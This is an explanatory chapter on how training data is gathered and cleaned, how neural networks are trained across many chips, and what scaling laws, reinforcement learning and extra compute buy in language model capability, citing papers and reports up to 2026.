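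Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several people judged each photograph. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but fewer people can tell a Burmese cat from other breeds. So the team collected many votes on a sample of photographs from each category to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. For the remaining photographs, they collected votes until the answer was reliable enough. Easy categories needed only a few votes per photograph, so most of the money could go on the hard ones.

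ImageNet grew to about 14 million images. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet won an annual competition that used a part of ImageNet with more than a million images in 1,000 categories. Having untrained people vote on labels works well when they can answer the question at a glance. It would be much less useful for medical scans, where even a large number of voters could agree on the wrong answer.

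### How web pages become training text

Training a language model does not require paid labellers, because the next token in the text is the right answer. The text still has to be worth predicting, and much of a typical web page is menus, buttons and legal notices.

Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) described how they turned three of the archive's crawls, 8.1 billion pages in total, into training text.

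1. **Extraction.** Web pages arrive as HTML, which mixes text with instructions for displaying it. The HTML can help software tell the main content from the menus, but processing it takes a lot of computing power. The researchers used Common Crawl's plain-text version, from which the archive had already stripped the display instructions. They had 35 terabytes of text.
2. **Language detection.** Many pages contain more than one language, so the researchers used software that splits a page into stretches of a single language. It processed the entire collection within a week. English made up 67% of the text, and German, the next most common language, less than 3%.
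3. **Removal of duplicates.** The line "Add to" appeared 1.37 billion times in the English text, and "Privacy Policy" appeared 55 million times. The researchers' program calculated a short number, called a hash, from each line, and discarded the line if that number had come up before. The hashes of all the English lines would not fit in memory, so the researchers first divided the text into parts in such a way that identical lines always went to the same part. This step removed about 80% of the English text.
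4. **Cleaning.** The researchers deleted unprintable characters and leftover HTML, replaced every email address with the same one, and split the text into sentences.

The result was 975 billion tokens of English. The training run in the earlier example would need 14.4 trillion tokens, about fifteen times as many.

Buck and colleagues did little to filter out bad pages. Heafield and colleagues had removed spam from the web collection they used for KenLM, and builders of newer datasets usually apply a range of quality filters. The French results suggest that cleaner text can make up for a smaller dataset. A language model trained on several smaller, cleaner collections of French text had a perplexity of 62.0, which is better than the 65.8 of the model trained on Common Crawl. In English, where Common Crawl had twenty times as much text, the Common Crawl model had a much lower perplexity, 58.6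 against 93.8.

The researchers also added growing amounts of Spanish web text to a system that translated from English to Spanish:

| Lines of web text added | BLEU, 2012 test | BLEU, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 200 million | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| 800 million | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 37.7 | 32.0 |

On the 2013 test, the first 50 million lines helped slightly more than the next 1.25 billion. Results on the 2012 test look better, but the researchers warned that some test sentences might have been in the web pages. The 2012 test may have been more exposed to this problem because it was older.

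Web crawling helped some languages far more than others. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, 73 had at least a gigabyte of text each before duplicates were removed. Saphra and colleagues wrote in 2023 that machine translation was still impossible for the vast majority of languages.

### Do simple models with more data win?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira generalised from Google's experience with translation and speech recognition, arguing that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less. Word combinations that are individually rare together make up much of what people write, so a program that memorises billions of combinations can do better than one that tries to summarise language in a few general rules.

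They also suggested that some tasks have a threshold. One example was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills a hole in a photograph, such as one left by removing a car, with a matching piece of another photograph. It worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

The experiments on confusable words support the claim as stated, since the simplest program with 10 million words beat every other program with one million. But the claim covers only cases where the simple model has more data than the elaborate one. When every program had a billion words, the simplest one came last. The comparison was fair for Google in 2009, because it could rely on having more data than its competitors. A researcher who can train any model on the same web archive has more reason to care about the algorithm.

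Halevy and colleagues also recommended using existing unlabelled data instead of hoping for labelled data. Today's language models do get most of their training from unlabelled text, though ImageNet showed that labelled data could be worth paying for too. The researchers' other advice was to rely on the words people already use and avoid abstract representations, which they considered hard to learn and liable to lose information. That advice turned out badly, because the lists of numbers inside a neural network are abstract representations of this kind and a large part of why neural networks beat n-grams.

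### Do breakthroughs wait for datasets?

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that datasets might be the main thing holding back human-level AI. He looked at six well-known advances and calculated how long each came after its main algorithm and its main dataset.

| Advance | Years after algorithm | Years after dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
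| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's recognition of objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's player of Atari video games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross says he reviewed the most publicised advances of the past thirty years, but he does not explain how he measured publicity or why he stopped at six. He also looked only at successes. A proper test would include large datasets that led to no advance and new algorithms that succeeded quickly on old data.

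His way of choosing dates also favours his conclusion. He dates an algorithm from the first publication of its ancestor, but a dataset from its latest version. He gives GoogLeNet 25 years because it was a variant of a much older kind of neural network, though the variant was new. He gives Watson's documents one year because IBM used a recent update, though Wikipedia, one of the sources, had existed since 2001. He gives Google's translation system 17 years, though Och had helped to invent some of its key methods only in 2003. Dating just GoogLeNet and the translation system from their newer methods reduces the average for algorithms from 18 years to 11.5.

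A short gap between a dataset and a breakthrough does not prove that researchers had been waiting for the data. People keep collecting data, so almost any new system will use a recent dataset. They also build datasets for problems they already expect to solve soon. And faster computers often arrived at the same time as the data. When Och moved to Google, he gained more machines and more text together, so we cannot tell from the dates which of the two his method had lacked.

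These six examples show that an old idea can become much more useful when researchers give it new data and hardware, but they are far too few to establish how often this happens, or that collecting datasets would speed up AI more than research on algorithms would.

Wissner-Gross also suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might enable machines to pass standardised human exams within a few years, given the right training data. Language models later passed many such exams, but they used the transformer, a neural network design published in 2017, and far more compute than anyone had used for training when he wrote the essay.

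## How one neural network is trained on many chips

In a MapReduce word count, the machines can work separately until the shuffle. Training a neural network is harder to divide because it is a long series of small steps, each starting from the parameters that the previous step produced. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

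In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described training a language model with batches of up to 16 million tokens. At that batch size, training on the 14.4 trillion tokens in the earlier example takes 900,000 steps. The 10,000 chips can divide the work only within each step, and they must complete a step every 9.6 seconds to finish in 100 days.

### Giving each chip part of the batch

The simplest way to share a step is data parallelism:

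1. Every chip starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The software splits the batch and gives each chip different examples.
3. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own examples and gets its own gradient.
4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every chip uses the average to update its copy. The copies are identical again, and the next step can begin.

Suppose two chips are training the flat-price model, and the parameter *a* is too low. The first chip's flats give a gradient of −6 for *a*, and the second chip's give −2, so the average is −4. If the software subtracts 0.01 times the average gradient from each parameter, both chips raise *a* by 0.04. A single chip processing all the flats would make the same change, apart from rounding.

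The expensive part is the exchange in the fourth step. A formula from Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, gives the traffic for each chip:

numbers exchanged per step ≈ 2 × parameters × (1 − 1/chips)

With many chips, the traffic per chip stays close to twice the number of parameters, because the chips first add up one another's gradients piece by piece and then distribute the totals. But the calculation per chip shrinks as more chips share the same batch, so communication takes up a growing part of each step.

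Sending gradients between machines over ordinary networks was already a problem for small models. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) considered a network with 250 million parameters, which take up a gigabyte. A GPU could calculate a gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending the gradient to another machine over standard Ethernet took at least 8 seconds.

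At two bytes per number, each chip training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have to exchange 1.6 terabytes per step. That would take 32 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits per second, more than three times the length of the step. The model also wouldn't fit on one chip, because its parameters alone take up 800 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Splitting the model itself

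Developers therefore also divide the model among chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers. The first chip runs its layers and passes the results to the second, and so on. If the chips processed the whole batch at once, only one chip would work at a time, so the software cuts the batch into smaller micro-batches. While the second chip works on the first micro-batch, the first chip starts on the next.

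Some chips still have to wait while the pipeline fills and empties. In the simplest version,

idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ micro-batches.

With four stages and four micro-batches, each chip's idle time is three-quarters of its working time. With 30 micro-batches, it falls to a tenth. Meta reduced idle time further by giving each GPU several short, separate groups of layers instead of a single long group.

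Tensor parallelism splits the table of parameters within a layer. If two chips each hold half of the table's columns, each can multiply the same input by its half to get half of the output. The chips must then combine their results, in every layer and for every micro-batch. They can't easily do other work during this exchange, because the next calculation needs the combined result.

Developers put tensor parallelism where the connections are fastest. For the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta kept it within servers of eight GPUs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a simulator of machine-learning hardware, reports that an automatic search through possible layouts arrived at the same choice. Data parallelism tolerates slower connections because chips can send gradients for some layers while still calculating others.

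A large run combines the methods. If 100 chips share each copy of the 400-billion-parameter model, 10,000 chips can hold 100 copies. Each chip then handles 4 billion parameters and exchanges about 16 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes a third of a second. In mixture-of-experts models, different chips also hold different experts, and the software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

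These methods work well on large clusters. When Fan and colleagues at Nvidia went from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs with a 2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, they kept 98% of the speed per GPU. Their test increased the amount of work in proportion to the number of chips (weak scaling), which is easier than using more chips to finish the same work sooner.

### Why adding chips stops saving time

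Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup when a fraction *p* of a job divides perfectly among *N* chips and the rest does not divide at all:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If 99% of the job can be divided among chips, 1,000 chips finish it only about 91 times as fast as one chip, and no number of chips can make it more than 100 times as fast. For 1,000 chips to be 900 times as fast as one, the part that cannot be divided must be no more than about 1/9,000 of the job. The same law explains why the cloud job in the 2010 example took 120 hours instead of 20.

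Meta's engineers got close to a perfect speedup over a limited range. When they doubled the number of GPUs from about 8,000 to 16,000 without enlarging the batch, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, so training ran about 1.9 times as fast.

A developer can use more chips by making the batch larger, but this eventually stops helping too. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, much as a poll is an estimate of a country's opinion. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch makes each step considerably more useful. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch again doubles the computation but hardly changes the step.

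The researchers called the turning point the critical batch size. Their formula can be rearranged to give the cost of reaching a chosen loss:

- steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)
- examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

The number of steps largely determines how long training takes, and the number of examples determines how much compute it uses.

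| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If a developer training at the critical batch size makes the batch ten times as large and uses ten times as many chips to process it, training takes 45% less time but uses 5.5 times as much compute.

McCandlish and colleagues based their derivation of the largest useful batch on simplifications that they themselves described as unfounded, so their experiments matter more. Across eight tasks, a measurement of the noise in the gradient predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of observations for the video game Dota 2. It also grows as the loss falls, so a run can make good use of more chips later on. Meta increased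 its batch during training from 4 million tokens to 16 million, to keep the early stage stable and make the later one efficient.

Colossus 2 has 150 times the computing power of the cluster used for the 100-day run, but these limits make it unlikely to finish that run in the 16 hours estimated earlier. With 900,000 steps, each step would have to take 0.064 seconds, but exchanging the gradients takes about 0.3 seconds in the layout described above. Dividing each copy among more chips would reduce that traffic but add other kinds. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond the critical size they would also require more compute.

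### Did the vision breakthrough of 2012 need a cluster?

We can judge how much clusters mattered to the early success of neural networks by comparing three systems from 2011 to 2013. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used by far the most machines. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained a billion-parameter network at Google on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

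"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) describes a network trained as five copies, each divided among 169 machines and given a different part of the data. A group of parameter servers kept the current parameters. Each copy fetched them, processed 100 images, sent back a gradient and started its next batch without waiting for the others. A slow machine therefore delayed only one copy, but some gradients were computed from parameters that were slightly out of date.

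After training on unlabelled images, one unit in the network could distinguish faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "not a face" would have scored 64.8%. The researchers then trained the network on ImageNet's labels, and it classified 15.8% of images correctly among about 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without the first stage of training, it scored 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from training a large network on labelled photographs.

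Coates and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, showed that so many machines were unnecessary by training a similar neural network in a couple of days on three machines. Each machine had four gaming GPUs, and fast InfiniBand links connected the machines. The neural network's best face detector was 88.2% accurate on a comparable test. The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported that Google's equipment cost about $1 million and the GPU system about $20,000.

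With 16 machines, the Stanford group could train a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days, but the accuracy of its best face detector fell to 86.5%, and that of its best cat detector fell from 73.0% to 69.4%. The researchers suspected that networks of this size needed new algorithms. The extra GPUs also did little to speed up small networks, which had too little computation to divide among them.

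AlexNet, the network that changed computer vision, was much smaller than either of these, with 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming GPUs, as they reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used two because each had only three gigabytes of memory. Each GPU held half of most layers, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a variant of AlexNet failed to include the right category in its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

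The breakthrough thus needed a large labelled dataset and fast chips, but no training cluster. Clusters helped only indirectly, through the search engines that had found the photographs. Better methods also mattered. In a test on a smaller set of images, a simpler formula for the network's units made a network learn six times as fast. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets should be enough to improve their results.

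### When clusters became necessary

In 2017, the larger version of the original transformer trained in three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That works out at 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 GPUs, according to *MLSYSIM*. One V100 at 30% utilisation would have needed about 270 years to train the model, and the parameters alone would have required more than ten times its memory.

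Training runs have since grown further. In 2023 Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,048 A100 GPUs in about 21 days, which is equivalent to about 118 years on one GPU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that the run reached 49% utilisation. A year later, Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for Llama 3. Developers need a cluster to train models of this kind, no matter how good their software is.

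### What happens during a large run

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one training run in unusual detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days.

In steady operation, the GPUs reached 21% utilisation, about half of Llama 3's figure, probably partly because a mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic relative to the data it has to store and move. The newer chips also have a much higher peak speed, so each one still did slightly more useful arithmetic per second than an H100 did for Llama 3.

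Training made lasting progress only 77% of the time. Other uses of the cluster took up 1.7 days of the rest, but the training job also had to recover from failures 103 times, or about once every five hours. Power faults sometimes shut down every machine. Faulty network cards made the job hang without an error message, and at one point expired login credentials crashed it.

To limit the damage from such failures, Reflection regularly saved a checkpoint, a 7.7-terabyte copy of everything needed to resume training. After a failure, the software typically took 9.7 minutes to find the problem, restart the job and complete a step. The GPUs then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it fully recovered. These slow restarts reduced average utilisation to 18%.

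The run used only about 14% (18% × 77%) of the computation the chips could theoretically have done in 21.9 days. Before the last fifth of the steps, Reflection installed software fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware, which raised productive time to 92%.

Meta had a similar experience training Llama 3. In 54 days there were 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of those. Meta still kept productive time above 90%, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Midday heat also changed the GPUs' speed by 1–2%.

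Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) reported in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. That is one failure per GPU every 3.4 years, so the GPUs are about as reliable as the computers in the earlier 10,000-machine example. A MapReduce job carries on when a machine fails, but in ordinary training all the chips have to stop and go back to the last checkpoint. At Meta this took 10 minutes, which left 8 productive minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

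The engineers' solution restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU. The other copies carry on with a smaller batch, and the repaired copy gets the current parameters from them when it rejoins. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant loss of model quality, but they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated to the full cluster.

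### Training across several sites

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one building. At Meta, a message between GPUs in different buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. The engineers therefore keep each copy of the model inside one building and exchange only gradients between buildings.

Connections between sites in different regions or countries are much slower. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, lists three things that ordinary large-scale training relies on and internet training lacks: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

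The main method for distant sites, DiLoCo, makes the chips communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, for example 24, without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue. Exchanging every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic between sites to one twenty-fourth. A later version divides the parameters into fragments and sends one fragment at a time, which avoids bursts of traffic.

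Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) went further by removing the need for groups of chips to wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and leaves out any that have failed. The design draws on the parameter servers Google had used for its YouTube network. The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average. With eight separate groups, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

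The method also needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and a 5-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as a normally trained one on language and image tests. The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method works for a model fifty times that size.

An academic test between distant sites was less successful. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) used a method based on DiLoCo to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Its perplexity was 34.7, worse than the 28.2 of a model trained at a single site. The method may still be useful to a research group with small allocations on several machines, but a company that can put all its chips in one place would have little reason to accept a worse model.

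Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is running the current model on many separate tasks to see which attempts succeed, and one attempt does not need the results of another. In Beam's reinforcement learning stage, about 80% of the job's resources went to generating attempts, and the software could usually replace a machine that failed during this work without stopping the training. The simulated computers on which the model tried out its actions ran in more than 20 clusters across four regions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

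## What additional compute buys in a trained model

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Scaling laws help with this choice. They are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs and then use to predict the loss of a much larger one. The best-known scaling law for language models is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

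N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Many words could reasonably follow "My sister's name is".
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
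- B/D^b is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text.

The exponents a and b determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks. If a is 0.35, a tenfold increase in parameters removes 55% of the parameter term. The two terms together make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower.

### Bigger models or more text?

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. According to *Scaling Laws*, a set of online study notes, many developers concluded that model size mattered most. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

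Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run.

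The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early stages of training, which made large models trained for few steps look better than they were. Correcting this improved results without extra compute, so it counts as algorithmic progress.

### The price of halving the reducible loss

Training compute is about 6 × N × D. When a developer splits it optimally between parameters (N) and tokens (D), halving the reducible loss means halving both terms. That takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters and 2^(1/b) times as many tokens, so compute must rise by a factor of 2^(1/a + 1/b).

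| Fit | a | b | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 7.7 times | 11.4 times | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |

The lower row comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 data points they reconstructed from a chart in the DeepMind paper. Their values for b and E differed significantly from the published ones. The new fit is more believable, partly because it agrees with DeepMind's own advice to increase parameters and tokens about equally, whereas the original exponents imply that tokens should grow noticeably faster than parameters.

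Returns diminish steeply with either fit. Halving the reducible loss a second time takes another 49-fold increase in compute, for a total of about 2,400 times the original amount. A tenfold increase removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

The total loss changes even less, because E stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the original fit for runs that divide their compute well:

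loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155)

This gives a loss of 1.94 with as much compute as GPT-3 (about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP) and 1.82 with the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the 100-day run in the earlier example. The 110-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by 6.5%.

These predictions are approximate because researchers chose the formula for its fit to past runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that usually extrapolates better. It cut the error of the most distant predictions by more than 80% in one test but by only 6% in another.

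The exponents also explain why developers often ignore DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. With the 2024 fit, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 26% more compute, but every answer takes half as much, so a company with many users uses less compute overall. The example run used 36 tokens per parameter. Beam used about 1,000 per active parameter, though the rule of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

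### Why a small fall in loss can matter

An average difference in loss of 0.12 or 0.13 per token has a large effect over a whole passage because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Over 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 1.82 assigns the actual text about 300,000 times the probability that the model with a loss of 1.94 does.

Average loss also changes very little when a model learns a rare skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a difficult calculation. A model that cannot do the calculation gives the right token a probability of 0.01, and a model that can gives it 0.9. Learning the skill lowers the loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. A user who needs the calculation would notice a large difference between two models with almost the same average loss.

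Long tasks also magnify small improvements in accuracy. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% it succeeds in 82%.

Developers cannot predict from this which abilities a given fall in loss will bring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), nevertheless argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and he published the losses of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

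### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied in December 2026 by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. 机器之心 reported the figures from his charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
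| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so the loss column is only useful for comparing models from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

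GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the extra compute improved the model. Its benchmark results were at least as good as earlier trends predicted, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, and it beat GPT-4o by 10 points. But OpenAI had found a more compute-efficient way to get a larger improvement, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that the company's next major model, GPT-5, took less compute to train.

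In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Models with lower loss still tend to be more capable when developers also do the later stages of training well. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3, compared with 0.237 and 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2.

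### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The models that improved without a lower loss used compute for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful approaches more likely, and for longer reasoning before each answer. The two methods work well together because reinforcement learning teaches the model which kinds of reasoning lead to right answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effects of additional compute on a pretrained model in January 2025. It trained the model further using only reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with answers that software could check. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning became much longer during training. The rate rose to 86.7% when DeepSeek used 64 times as much inference compute, having the model answer each question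 64 times and taking the most common answer.

Progress on broader measures sped up at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models but does not prove that they caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML.

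In reinforcement learning, if a program only marks the final answer right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt, even after 50,000 tokens of reasoning. In pretraining, each token can supply up to about 16 bits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, although a model that already predicts well learns much less from each one. The single bit may still be more useful, because it shows whether the model's reasoning worked, which ordinary text seldom does.

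*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the boost from reinforcement learning happens only once. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount 100-fold while only doubling the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the whole budget. The post estimates that this one-time boost moved the trend in task length forward by less than a year. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes a related worry, that AI systems have improved mainly because developers keep spending more on each answer. One test is whether the cost of completing tasks is doubling faster than their length.

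The best mix of training and reasoning depends on how many answers people need. Gundlach and colleagues assume that doubling inference compute helps as much as doubling training compute. Under that assumption, making 1,000-token answers ten times as long for the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take less compute than a training run ten times as big, for up to about 43 billion answers. A mathematician with one hard problem should use longer reasoning, while a company serving a billion people might do better to train more. The assumption can hold only over a limited range, because some questions need facts that the model never learned, and extra reasoning can even make an answer worse.

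### Will small budgets catch up?

If each halving of the reducible loss takes at least 49 times as much compute, the companies that spend the most may be buying less and less of an advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* develops this argument with a simple model of two developers. One spends $1,000 on training every year. The other, the leader, starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold.

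The paper's formula gives these results:

| Years from start | Leader's spending | Difference in loss | Small developer's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The difference in loss between the two developers peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both approach the same minimum. By the twentieth year the leader would have to spend roughly what the world produces in a year, so in reality its spending would slow and the gap would close sooner.

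But the delay in the last column keeps growing. This delay is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the small developer's current one. After ten years, the small developer has what the leader had almost five years earlier. Whether that counts as catching up depends on the use. An old model may be good enough for sorting emails, but the owner of the newer model could have a decisive advantage in finding security flaws before an attacker does.

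Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% risk of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens for a difference of 0.20 and about 265 for a difference of 0.01. Even 265 tokens is less than a page, though they see the increase as a sign of convergence.

The paper's evidence from actual models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best came much closer to the overall leaders on benchmarks. When models were compared by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The argument also assumes that small developers benefit fully from new algorithms, which is false if companies keep their methods secret or if the methods work only at large scale.

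*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect small models to miss some skills entirely. In the scaling formula, unlimited text removes B/D^b but leaves A/N^a, so a small model's loss can never fall below E + A/N^a. With the 2024 exponents, a model less than about a seventh the size of an optimally trained one could not match its loss, however much text it trained on. With the original exponents, the limit is about a tenth. Huang and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold for unlimited data, so they tested the idea experimentally.

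Small networks of different widths were first trained on 32 simple tasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Narrow networks learned the common tasks and failed on rare ones, and training ten times as long did not help. A rare task was then withheld for 1,280 steps at a time. The narrow networks improved a little whenever it came back and then lost the improvement, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well, so their updates for those tasks were weak and the rare skill could build up.

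Researchers trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with invented tasks added, and only the larger models learned the rare and complicated tasks. The largest model was still very small by 2026 standards, so the experiment doesn't show which skills a model with 100 billion parameters would miss.

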